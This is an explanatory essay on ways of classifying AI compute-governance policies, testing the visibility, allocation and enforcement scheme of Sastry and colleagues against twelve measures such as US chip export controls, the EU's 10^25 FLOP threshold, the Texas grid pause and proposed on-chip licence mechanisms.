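# Ways of Classifying Policies on AI Computing Power

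## Computing power as something to govern, and what a classification should do

AI models learn and run on specialised chips, usually thousands of them at once. People in the field use "compute" to mean both these chips and the computing power they supply. Since about 2022, several governments have used compute to govern AI. The United States barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese organisations in October 2022. The US, Britain and the EU have paid for public computing facilities. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required companies to report very large training runs to the government.

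Such measures bind different people at different times and for different reasons, so there is more than one sensible way to sort them. They can be grouped by what they enable a government to do (see who is building AI, steer its development, or stop rule-breaking), by their aim, by whom they target, or by when they apply. Whether one way is better than another depends partly on the properties of compute and partly on the purpose of the classification.

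### Chips, clusters and training runs

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI chip as a high-end chip for data centres and AI work. This excludes the graphics card in a gaming computer, although it does similar arithmetic. A cluster is any amount of compute that works as a single system. Its chips normally sit in one data centre, because communication between distant chips wastes time.

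A training run is the computation that produces a model. The chips pass large amounts of data through the model and adjust its internal numbers, the weights, to improve its predictions. Inference is the computation a finished model uses to answer a request, for example by predicting the next word of a reply. One inference takes a tiny fraction of the compute of a training run, but a popular service runs inference all day for millions of people. Around 2021, before ChatGPT's release, Amazon's cloud division estimated that inference made up 90 per cent of its workload, and the chip designer Nvidia estimated 80 to 90 per cent.

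Most AI developers rent their chips from a compute provider, a company that sells remote access to AI chips in its data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated this market outside China when Sastry and colleagues wrote. So one company often owns the hardware while another trains the model, and a rule about a training run can place a duty on either.

The unit for all this is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP measure the size of a job, as kilometres measure the length of a journey. FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, measure the speed of a chip or a cluster. The size of a training run follows from four quantities:

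FLOP = number of chips × speed of each chip in FLOP/s × time in seconds × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their rated speed that the chips reach in practice, since they spend part of the time waiting for data and for one another. Suppose a developer runs 20,000 chips for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) at 40 per cent utilisation, and take 10^15 FLOP/s as a round figure for the speed of each chip:

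20,000 × 10^15 × 7,776,000 × 0.4 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The 2023 executive order set the reporting threshold for models at 10^26 operations, so this run would have stayed below it. The same cluster would have crossed the threshold after about 145 days, or within the same 90 days at 65 per cent utilisation. An outsider who knows the number and type of a company's chips can work out what it could train, but working out what it did train also requires the training time and utilisation, which the operator knows best.

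The order also set a threshold for clusters, at 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that speed running at full utilisation would take a little under twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.

Developers increasingly train models with less precise numbers, which chips process faster, so a chip's speed depends on the number format. For this reason, Sastry and colleagues prefer the broader term "operations per second" to FLOP/s.

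### Four properties that make compute governable

Compute is one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms, and all three need skilled people. The case for governing AI through compute rather than the other inputs rests on four properties that Sastry and colleagues set out: compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated.

Large clusters are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues calculate that an Amazon cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling and storage. A data centre on that scale can cover several football fields and needs permits and a power connection. But an owner could build underground or inside another industrial site, and most large data centres contain mainly ordinary computers. A satellite picture of the building doesn't show whether anyone is training an AI model in it,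 or which one.

Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds them can keep others from using them, as a last resort by unplugging the network cable. They are also rivalrous, meaning that while one customer uses a chip's capacity, nobody else can use it. But once someone has published an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

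Computing power can be quantified, as in the calculation above. Officials can count chips and look up their speed, memory and communication bandwidth. They have no comparable measure for talent. The nearest substitutes, such as citation counts, vary by field and favour older researchers.

A few firms control the critical steps in the supply chain. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract market for the most advanced generations of chips, and Samsung had the rest. Both depend on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, to print the finest patterns. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors. A government with influence over one of these firms can affect the supply of most of the world's advanced AI chips. This concentration is the most vulnerable to change of the four properties. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that it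 may not last, and cite a relatively advanced chip that a Chinese manufacturer had already produced for Huawei's phones.

The paper rates each input to AI, and the trained model that results, as high, medium or low on each property. Compute is rated high four times, while data, algorithms and talent never are. The trained model is rated high once, for concentration. These ratings are the contributors' judgements rather than measurements, and they acknowledge in a footnote that their focus on deep learning, an unusually compute-intensive branch of AI, tilts the analysis towards compute. The ranking still seems right for the big clusters of advanced chips they have in mind, but it is less convincing at smaller scales. Running a single copy of a finished model may take only a few dozen chips, which are neither conspicuous nor hard to get. If developers learned to spread a training run over many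 distant data centres, even the largest runs would become harder to detect.

### What a classification is for, and two ways to make one

Doctors, hospital accountants and insurers all rely on a classification of diseases. *Understanding Classification*, a textbook chapter, uses this example to show that one scheme can serve both diagnosis and billing. But these users' needs can conflict when two illnesses have the same cause and very different costs, because a doctor would group them and an insurer would separate them.

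In *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013) require the classifier to decide first who will use the scheme and for what, then derive every category from that purpose. They use computers as an example. A buyer who cares about processing power needs categories such as memory and processor speed, while a buyer who cares about everyday use needs to know how many programs the machine runs at once and what its interface is like. They conclude that there is no "best" or "correct" scheme, only a more or less useful one.

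Classifications of compute policies also have different uses. A company's lawyer wants to know which rules apply to the company. A minister choosing between two proposals wants to know whether they do the same job. Someone looking for what governments have neglected needs a scheme with room for measures that do not exist yet, which is hard to provide when the categories are based on existing measures.

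That difficulty goes back to an old distinction between typologies and taxonomies. The sociologist Kenneth Bailey (1994) wrote that "a typology is conceptual while a taxonomy is empirical," as quoted in Open Measure's *Taxonomy (Dictionary Entry)*, part of a non-profit reference wiki. Someone who moves into a new kitchen and labels the drawers "cutlery", "baking" and "tools" before unpacking has made a typology. Someone who unpacks first, sorts similar things into piles and then names the piles has made a taxonomy. Only the first method can leave a category empty, because the second creates categories from things already there.

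In research, the groups often come from cluster analysis, a statistical technique that sorts cases by similarity. Many writers ignore the distinction. Nickerson and colleagues surveyed 73 papers that proposed classifications, mostly in information systems and computing, and found no relation between the term in a paper's title and how the researchers had worked. Thirty of the papers did not identify a method. Nickerson and colleagues use "taxonomy" for both kinds of classification and recommend going back and forth between concepts and cases.

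In a 2002 paper, the political scientist Kevin B. Smith applied the distinction between typologies and taxonomies to public policy. He saw the central difficulty with typologies as finding an objective way to assign actual policies to the categories. He argued for taxonomies with empirical criteria, and suggested basing them on people's perceptions of policies. He tried this by surveying students about 11 policies to see which had the features of "morality policy", in which the dispute is over basic values. Abortion, same-sex marriage and prostitution ranked highest.

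A survey suits that question well, because whether an issue counts as moral depends largely on how people see it. It suits compute policy less, because we can tell whether a rule binds the seller or the buyer of a chip by reading the rule. There are also few compute policies, and a statistical grouping of a dozen would mostly reflect which dozen someone had picked. Classifications of compute policy are therefore likely to be typologies or mixtures. Sastry and colleagues call their division into visibility, allocation and enforcement a "bespoke taxonomy". They arrived at it by trial and error on a set of possible measures, drawing on some earlier theory. In Bailey's terms it is a mixture, and Smith's worry fully applies to it.

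### Four criteria

Nickerson and colleagues formally define a taxonomy as a set of dimensions D₁ to Dₙ. Each dimension Dᵢ consists of at least two characteristics, which must be "mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive", so every object has exactly one characteristic in each dimension. AI researchers still use this definition. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026), which sorts the technical rules by which AI agents exchange messages, adopts it along with the rest of the method. The definition yields two criteria for classifying policies, and two more come from Smith's objection and from how Nickerson and colleagues treat empty places.

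**Categories exclude one another.** A wardrobe with one shelf for summer clothes and another for sports clothes has two places for running shorts. This kind of overlap usually comes from mixing two questions, in this case when a garment is worn and what it is worn for. Treating season and use as separate dimensions solves the problem, because the shorts are then "summer" on the first and "sport" on the second. Overlap between policy categories is often a sign of the same mistake, though sometimes one measure does serve two purposes.

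**Categories should cover every case.** A household with bins for paper, glass and metal has nowhere to put a plastic bottle. A fourth bin marked "other" would cover it, but if half the rubbish ends up there, the sorting has achieved little. Nickerson and colleagues therefore also require a taxonomy to be "robust", meaning that it has enough categories to tell the objects apart. They want it to be concise enough to remember too, which favours fewer categories, and they leave the balance to judgement.

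**Different people file a case alike.** Suppose two volunteers in a second-hand bookshop sort books into "literature" and "popular fiction". Each book goes on one shelf and none is left over, so the scheme passes the first two tests, but one volunteer files Agatha Christie under literature and the other under popular fiction. This is the difficulty Smith describes. The volunteers would agree nearly every time if they shelved by the author's surname. Nickerson and colleagues do not include this test among their conditions, which the researcher who builds the scheme checks alone. The test is easy to apply, at least in principle, by giving two people the same definitions and cases and counting how often they agree. But the schemes people agree on most readily may be the least interesting, as shelving by surname shows little about the novels themselves.

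**Empty categories are informative.** In the wardrobe example, now sorted by season and by use, the place for winter sports clothes might be empty. The owner may need to go shopping, or may not do sport in winter. Noticing the gap raises the question, but answering it takes some knowledge of the owner.

One of Nickerson and colleagues' rules is too strict for a search for missing policies. They treat an empty combination of characteristics as a possible opportunity, as did Nickerson, Varshney and colleagues in an earlier version of the work, *Taxonomy development in information systems*. When they sorted mobile phone applications on seven dimensions, they found none that let a private group of users report information without a financial transaction, and suggested one in which older people tell their friends how they are. But if no object at all has a given characteristic, their list of conditions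 requires the researcher to find an example or delete the characteristic. This is sensible for phone applications, but in a search for missing policies it could remove a kind of measure that no government has tried, which is what the search is meant to find.

Open Measure's *Conceptual Classification (Dictionary Entry)* reports Bailey's view that the cells of a typology stand for concepts rather than actual cases, so a typology can include an empty category. But this also lets anyone invent a category and then point out that it is empty. An empty category matters only if there is a reason, independent of the scheme, to think that a measure of that kind could exist and that someone would have a use for it.

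## Twelve measures used to test the classifications

Sorting actual policies can reveal problems in a classification that looks tidy, so the comparisons that follow test each one on twelve measures. These measures make a good test because they give governments different powers, apply at different points between the chip factory and the finished model, and have aims as different as military advantage and a stable electricity grid. Governments have adopted seven of them, though the US has since revoked one. In early December 2026, the other five were still proposals or had only partly come into force.

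The twelve measures lean towards the United States, and a set chosen in Beijing would look different. They include a Texas pause on grid connections, whose author was worried about electricity and water rather than AI models. A classification of compute policies has to give that measure a category or explain why it doesn't belong.

### Export controls on AI chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the branch of the US Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 7 October 2022 under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Exporters need a licence, and the bureau has mostly applied a "presumption of denial", meaning it expects to refuse. According to a later bureau notice, it strengthened the rules in October 2023 to limit China's ability to buy or make advanced chips.

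The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a much wider scheme that never took effect, would have set up tiered licensing worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The bureau formally withdrew most of it in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Policy on China had loosened in the meantime. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip there in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government, as JD Supra (2026), a legal news service, reported. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the conditions. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip reads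 its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second and a total processing performance, or TPP, below 21,000. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, which is about the H200's score. Exporters may ship to China and Macau no more than half as many units of a product as they ship to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must also check each shipment, though it may check only a sample.

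Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, because Beijing also restricts these imports, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

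The American government was by then tightening the rules again. Since 19 November 2026 exporters have needed licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American companies there. Exporters also need licences for the United Arab Emirates unless the transaction involves only preapproved parties, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Congress may go further with the AI Overwatch Act, which would keep Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, one generation ahead of the H200, out of China for at least 18 months. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an earlier version by 42 votes to 2, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs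 on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

### Controls on chipmaking equipment

A country that cannot buy the best chips can try to make them, so the US also restricts sales of chipmaking machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a computer scientist's review of the field, singles out ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines.

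Because ASML is Dutch, the US needs either the Dutch government's cooperation or a legal claim over foreign goods, and it has used both. The Netherlands and Japan, the other big supplier, introduced their own licensing in 2023. The American claim rests on the foreign direct product rule, under which the US can require a licence for an item made abroad if American technology helped to produce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended that claim to more equipment. At the same time the bureau added 140 organisations to its Entity List, a register of foreign parties to whom exporters may not ship controlled goods without a licence, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024).

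These controls remain in force. The MATCH Act, part of the same defence package as the AI Overwatch Act, would extend them by having US officials negotiate with allies for a set period and then apply American controls abroad. Earlier drafts would have stopped ASML's staff from maintaining restricted machines already in China. Under the latest version, they would need American permission to do so, Eastland reports. ASML has told investors to expect about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

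### Subsidies for chip plants

Governments also pay companies to build chip plants at home. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 gave the Commerce Department $39 billion for manufacturing incentives and created a 25 per cent tax credit for investment in plants. As enacted, the credit covered plants whose construction began before the end of 2026. Congress raised it to 35 per cent in 2025. Companies that take a grant must accept ten-year limits on expanding advanced chip production in China.

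TSMC won up to $6.6 billion for its plants in Arizona. Companies receive such grants in stages, as they reach construction and production milestones, so payments continue for years after an award. In August 2025 the government exchanged Intel's unpaid grants for a stake of about 10 per cent in the company. The European Union has had a Chips Act since September 2023, with a target of €43 billion in public and private investment by 2030. Both laws support chips in general, including the ordinary ones in cars, and not just AI chips.

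### Public compute for researchers

University researchers can seldom afford time on large clusters, and several governments provide it to them. The US National Science Foundation launched the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024, with help from other federal agencies and from companies that contribute computing time. A task force set up under an act of Congress had asked for $2.6 billion over six years, far more than the pilot has received. In 2023 and again in 2025, members of Congress introduced the CREATE AI Act, which would establish NAIRR permanently in law.

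Britain's equivalent is the AI Research Resource. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, and in January 2025 the government promised to expand the whole resource twentyfold by 2030. EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU and its member states, buys supercomputers and shares them among researchers and companies. By October 2025 it had chosen 19 sites as "AI factories", where start-ups and universities can apply for computing time.

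Assuming round figures of 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 40 per cent utilisation, the whole of Isambard-AI could perform 10^25 FLOP in about 53 days. A single project that used that much computation to produce a general-purpose model for the European market would be subject to the heaviest duties in the EU's AI law. In practice, Isambard-AI's operators divide its time among many smaller projects.

### The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP

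Under the EU AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. At the same round figures, a cluster of 20,000 chips passes the threshold on the fifteenth day of training.

The developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, and order a company to restrict a model or take it off the market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

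The threshold may soon be outdated. Ansari notes that the compute behind the largest models has doubled about every six months, and cites a recommendation from Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it regularly. At that rate, growth in compute would offset a tenfold increase in the threshold in about 20 months. The Commission can change the number, but the law has no formula for doing so. Ansari also observes that regulators rely on the developers' own figures and cannot check them independently.

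### Cluster reporting under Executive Order 14110

The American order of October 2023 covered computing clusters as well as models. Anyone who acquired or owned a large enough cluster had to report its location and computing power to the government. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require information from industry.

Owners had to report any cluster with a capacity of more than 10^20 operations per second and network links of more than 100 gigabits per second between its machines, even if nobody was training anything on it. Reaching that capacity takes 100,000 chips that each run at 10^15 FLOP/s. The network condition excluded warehouses full of chips that could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together.

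President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had completed a rule for regular reports. Ansari treats the episode as proof that such reporting is administratively feasible. The evidence is thin, because the order lasted less than 15 months and, as Ansari concedes, nobody tested how accurate or complete the reports would be if a company tried to hide something.

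### The Texas pause on grid connections

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered the Texas utility regulator and the state's grid operator, ERCOT, to audit every data centre waiting to connect to the grid (Cobler 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). ERCOT paused Batch Zero, its first group study of large power users, the same day. It also stopped giving data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more permission to switch on. At the power draw per chip of the Amazon cluster in Sastry and colleagues' example, 75 megawatts would supply fewer than 60,000 chips, even if none of the power went to cooling.

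The order relied on the governor's authority over state agencies, not on any law on AI. It was prompted by a queue of requests to connect to the grid, totaling an estimated 474 gigawatts, according to Walton (2026), *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*. The record demand on the Texas grid is a little over 90 gigawatts. Much of the queue is speculative. In September ERCOT excluded 373 projects, with a combined demand of 302.2 gigawatts, from Batch Zero, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*.

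As of 28 November, National Law Review had found no sign that ERCOT had lifted the pause on grid approvals. Many people believed by late November that it was over, because a separate pause had ended. Abbott had told the state's environmental agency on 21 September to stop issuing permits for data centres, and the agency resumed in mid-November. ERCOT had until 10 December to report its findings, and the regulator planned to discuss them a week later.

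By then Abbott had lost the 3 November election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised an immediate moratorium on data centres until legislators pass stricter rules, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. She takes office in January 2027.

### Identity checks on cloud customers and limits on remote access

A company that cannot import an AI chip can rent one abroad. After the US tightened its export rules in October 2023, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced chips. It appeared that Chinese firms could lawfully use those chips remotely, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

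One possible response is a general duty on cloud companies to identify their customers, as banks must. Executive Order 14110 provided for such checks on foreign customers of American providers, and the Commerce Department published a draft rule in January 2024, but it never became a general duty. Ansari points out that a customer turned away by one provider could split the work among several others, so the checks would depend on providers sharing information.

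The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is narrower. Exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit applies anywhere in the world, and linked data centres count as one. It equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch conversion in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). For 16-bit numbers, the limit is 12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17. At 40 per cent utilisation, that capacity would take about 386 days to perform 10^25 FLOP, so the limit covers clusters far smaller than those that train the largest models.

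In effect, the rule regulates the customer through the chip seller. Exporters must keep records of the data centre's identity checks and treat a refusal to provide information as a warning sign, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers or social media users see next.

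The rule's official purpose is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The bureau's legal power to do this is doubtful. It had long advised that its regulations did not cover selling computing capacity as a service, because the seller ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had also urged Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act, which makes little sense if it already had the authority. The bureau now maintains that the 2023 rule covered such services all along. The AI Overwatch Act's provisions on remote access might settle the question if the act becomes law.

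### Location verification for chips

An export licence names a destination, but someone can move the chip elsewhere after customs officers have seen it. One way to check a chip's location is for a server at a known place to send it a message, and for the chip to sign a reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but cannot make it arrive sooner than the distance allows.

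Within a year of becoming law, the Chip Security Act would make the US Commerce Department require a safeguard of this kind on exported advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill, the third in the defence package, in March 2026. The committee's text leaves the department a wide choice and also allows physical measures, including periodic audits of the buyer's premises, so a department that chose audits might never require chips to report their location. Rehman, writing as a layperson in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), objects that owners who expect an inspection can move chips beforehand, and adds that nuclear inspectors avoid this by coming at short notice.

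Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking was untested and perhaps infeasible. Then, around the start of December 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the US to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report processors' locations for government audits. Eastland reports the announcement but no independent test of the software. A supplier's contract terms may therefore lead to the first large deployment of tracking before any law requires it.

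### An international chip registry

A registry would record the serial number, owner and location of every advanced AI chip. Manufacturers would enter each new chip, and owners would report each sale or scrapping, much as they do with cars. Registering new chips would be easy because there are few manufacturers. Later entries would depend on owners, who may have reasons not to report, so the registry would need inspections or location checks to stay accurate.

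Sastry and colleagues list an international registry as a possible measure. Ansari describes a proposal by Ramiah and colleagues, the "Global Compute Pause Button", that combines registries with limits on how much computation a chip may perform. Ansari says such international schemes are conceptual or in early negotiation. No such scheme operates under a treaty or an international body.

Some partial national records exist. Under the November 2026 rule, exporters who use the exception for American companies in the five newly restricted countries must report those shipments. Malaysia's trade minister announced the same month that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. The governments involved have no agreed way to combine these records.

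### A compute reserve that buys and releases chips

A compute reserve would apply the idea of an oil reserve, which governments have used for decades, to AI chips. In 2022, for example, the US released 180 million barrels from its Strategic Petroleum Reserve to bring down fuel prices. An agency running a compute reserve would buy chips to slow the growth of private AI development or build up a stock, and sell or rent them out to speed development up or help users who had run short. Sastry and colleagues list changing the overall pace of AI progress among the things governments could do through compute, and a reserve would be one way to do that.

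A reserve would be expensive to run on a scale that mattered. If chips cost $30,000 each, 100,000 of them, enough for a single cluster at the threshold of Executive Order 14110, would cost $3 billion before buildings and electricity. Chips also age much faster than oil. The H200 is already two generations behind Nvidia's leading Rubin chips, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes, so chips kept in boxes would lose value every year. The reserve could instead run its chips and rent out time on them. It would then resemble the public clusters described above, except that the agency would vary the supply on purpose.

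The idea remains a proposal, without the kind of legislative progress that the Chip Security Act has made.

### Chips that stop or slow down when a licence lapses

Some engineers propose building licence checks into the chip itself. The chip would store a public key to check that each licence came from the authority in charge. Each licence would allow a set amount of computation, which circuits on the chip would count down. At zero, the chip would stop or run at reduced speed until it received a new licence. An allowance of 10^21 FLOP would last a chip running at 10^15 FLOP/s about eleven and a half days. Because the limit takes effect without an outside signal, an owner couldn't avoid it by disconnecting the chip from the internet.

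Ansari distinguishes three designs. In the first, by Petrie, thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip each check the licence independently. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100. The second design puts the checks in a single guarded processor, which is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure. The third reuses counters that the H100 already has for tracking its own operations. It would be the cheapest, but Ansari considers it the weakest against a determined owner because engineers built the counters for debugging and software can access them.

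Ansari cites Barnett and colleagues' finding that no working prototypes of on-chip mechanisms existed, and Aarne and colleagues' estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them. Aarne and colleagues allow another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If the firms had started in December 2026, these estimates would put widespread use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

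## Visibility, allocation and enforcement

The best-known classification of compute policies, by Sastry and colleagues, distinguishes three government powers: visibility, allocation and enforcement. A government gains visibility when it makes companies report their clusters, because it learns who has a lot of compute. It uses allocation when it lends computing time to universities, which changes who can do AI research. It has enforcement power if it can switch off a chip to stop someone from using it. Sastry and colleagues call each power a "capacity", by analogy with state capacity, the political scientists' term for what a state is able to do, such as collect taxes.

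Visibility is the ability to understand who develops and uses AI, and how. Allocation is the ability to steer AI development by changing which people and projects have AI capabilities, and compute is the easiest input to redistribute. The paper first defines enforcement as the ability to respond when someone breaks a law or norm on AI. All three are means to other aims, and a government might want any of them for public safety, military advantage or fair access.

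### Four mechanisms for each capacity

The paper illustrates each capacity with four mechanisms. It presents these ideas as brief and exploratory, and its contributors disagree about which of them, if any, would be desirable.

The easiest way to gain **visibility** is to use public information. AI companies often don't publish exactly how much compute they used to build a model, but news reports and satellite images give a rough idea of who has enough chips to build a leading one. Analysts can extrapolate trends in compute to forecast what companies or countries could build in a few years.

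Public information shows who has chips better than it shows who uses them. Most developers rent chips, so a second mechanism would require cloud companies to check their customers' identities and report very large jobs, and developers to report their own large training runs. The same records would help after an accident. If officials could trace harmful output to a particular model, the compute provider could shut the model down and identify the customer running it.

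An international chip registry would help auditors find out who diverted a chip. Each chip would need a unique identifier, and engineers have yet to work out how to add one cheaply without damaging the chip. Sastry and colleagues worry less about factories making unregistered "ghost chips", because a plant near the state of the art is so difficult to build.

The last visibility mechanism, workload monitoring, would show what the chips are doing. Traffic patterns help distinguish clusters that serve customers, which constantly exchange data with the internet, from clusters that train models, which usually read data stored on site. Chips could also keep secure logs, which a developer would show to an inspector to prove how much computation a run had used, ideally without revealing anything else.

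**Allocation** includes both giving compute and withholding it. A government can subsidise compute for research it favours, such as work on public health or defence against cyberattacks. It can also redistribute compute between countries. Negative redistribution makes it harder for particular countries to acquire compute, because they are rivals or because they fail to regulate AI. The paper's example is American export controls. Positive redistribution ensures that particular countries, such as poorer ones with few data centres of their own, have compute.

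Sending chips to a poor country may achieve little if the country lacks the electricity, water supply or technicians for a large data centre. Sastry and colleagues therefore suggest first reserving some existing capacity for these countries at a subsidised price, and building up local expertise over a longer period. They also point out that the two kinds of redistribution can conflict. A government worried about misuse would prefer chips to go to countries whose officials can supervise them. Those countries tend to be richer, so a rule that kept chips from weak states would mostly exclude poor countries.

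A government could also speed up AI progress everywhere by subsidising chip production, or slow it down by limiting production or running a compute reserve. Sastry and colleagues imagine a reserve whose managers review the evidence every six months. If the managers decided that AI was advancing too fast for society to adapt, they might fill only half of each order from the previous six months and hold back the rest for at least another six months.

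The remaining allocation mechanism is a joint project, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory. Governments would share the cost of a cluster that few of them could afford alone. They could build trust by raising their contributions gradually, each in response to the others. The project would also provide some visibility, because a country that spends heavily on it is less likely to be hiding another of the same size.

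**Enforcement** mechanisms mostly limit what people can do with chips they already own or rent. One mechanism caps networking, so that chips exchange data at full speed within a fixed group but only slowly with anything outside it. An owner could then run many small jobs but couldn't efficiently combine the groups for a huge training run. Another is remote enforcement, in which a chip must prove to a regulator that it is operating legitimately and stops or slows down if it can't. For example, a chip might need a valid licence to run.

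Under multiparty control, chips would start a large job only after several parties, perhaps a regulator and an independent auditor, had approved it with digital signatures. Nuclear weapons have comparable locks, called permissive action links, which take more than one authorised person to open. In the most conventional mechanism, cloud companies would limit how much compute a customer could use until it met certain conditions, such as handing over the results of an audit, and could cut off the customer's access for a violation. A regulator would set the conditions, because cloud companies earn money by granting access. Sastry and colleagues call the technological enforcement mechanisms "highly speculative" and recommend combining them with ordinary inspections and penalties.

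### Where the three categories came from

Sastry and colleagues knew of no standard classification they could use, and traces of their own earlier attempt survive in two sources from Lennart Heim, one of the paper's lead contributors. His April 2023 interview for the Future of Life Institute, *Lennart Heim on Compute Governance*, has chapters on monitoring, restricting and subsidising compute. His reading list *Transformative AI and Compute*, which he last fully updated in November 2023, still divides the field into monitoring, restricting and promoting access.

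By February 2024, monitoring had become visibility, and promotion had become part of allocation. Restriction no longer had its own category. Some restrictions, such as export controls, now fell mainly under allocation, and others, such as limits on a cloud customer, fell under enforcement. Most difficulties with the three-part classification occur at the boundary between allocation and enforcement.

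Sastry and colleagues credit two earlier bodies of work. They owe their emphasis on visibility and enforcement to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities share pastures, fisheries and irrigation water without ruining them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she listed features common to long-lasting arrangements, such as monitoring how much each user took and imposing penalties that started mild and grew with repeated offences. The monitors were often users themselves or people who answered to the users, whereas governments would run a registry that companies report to.

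The communities Ostrom studied also practiced a kind of allocation, with rules about how much each user could take. But those rules protected a resource that people might otherwise exhaust. Training a model doesn't exhaust the world's chips, and the worry is more about what the model can do. A government that allocates compute for this reason needs some idea of which technologies it wants developed first.

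Sastry and colleagues take that idea from differential technological development, a principle that Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues set out in 2022. The principle is to change the order in which technologies arrive, so that those that reduce risk come before those that create it. Priority goes to safety technologies, defensive technologies and substitutes. For a poisonous pesticide, these would be, respectively, a sprayer that leaks less, an antidote, and a harmless pesticide that works equally well.

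Applied to compute, the principle suggests giving defensive projects a head start. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a capability that needs a large cluster today will eventually run on hardware too ordinary to regulate. Before then, society could use the compute it can still govern to prepare defences. This argument gives allocation a purpose beyond fairness or rivalry between states, but it assumes that officials can tell in advance which projects are defensive. Software that finds security flaws, for example, is also useful to attackers.

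### Two definitions of enforcement

The paper first defines enforcement as the ability to respond to violations. Its section on enforcement broadens this to a regulator's capacity "to prevent or respond to violations of rules". A diagram near the start gives a third definition, the ability to ensure compliance, which is closer to the broader one. The first definition would cover a speed camera, which catches drivers who have gone too fast, but not a device in the engine that stops the car from going too fast.

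Defining enforcement narrowly, as a response to something an actor has done, would exclude two of the paper's four enforcement mechanisms. A chip's networking cap applies regardless of what its owner has done, and multiparty control stops a risky training run before it starts. The paper therefore needs the wider definition.

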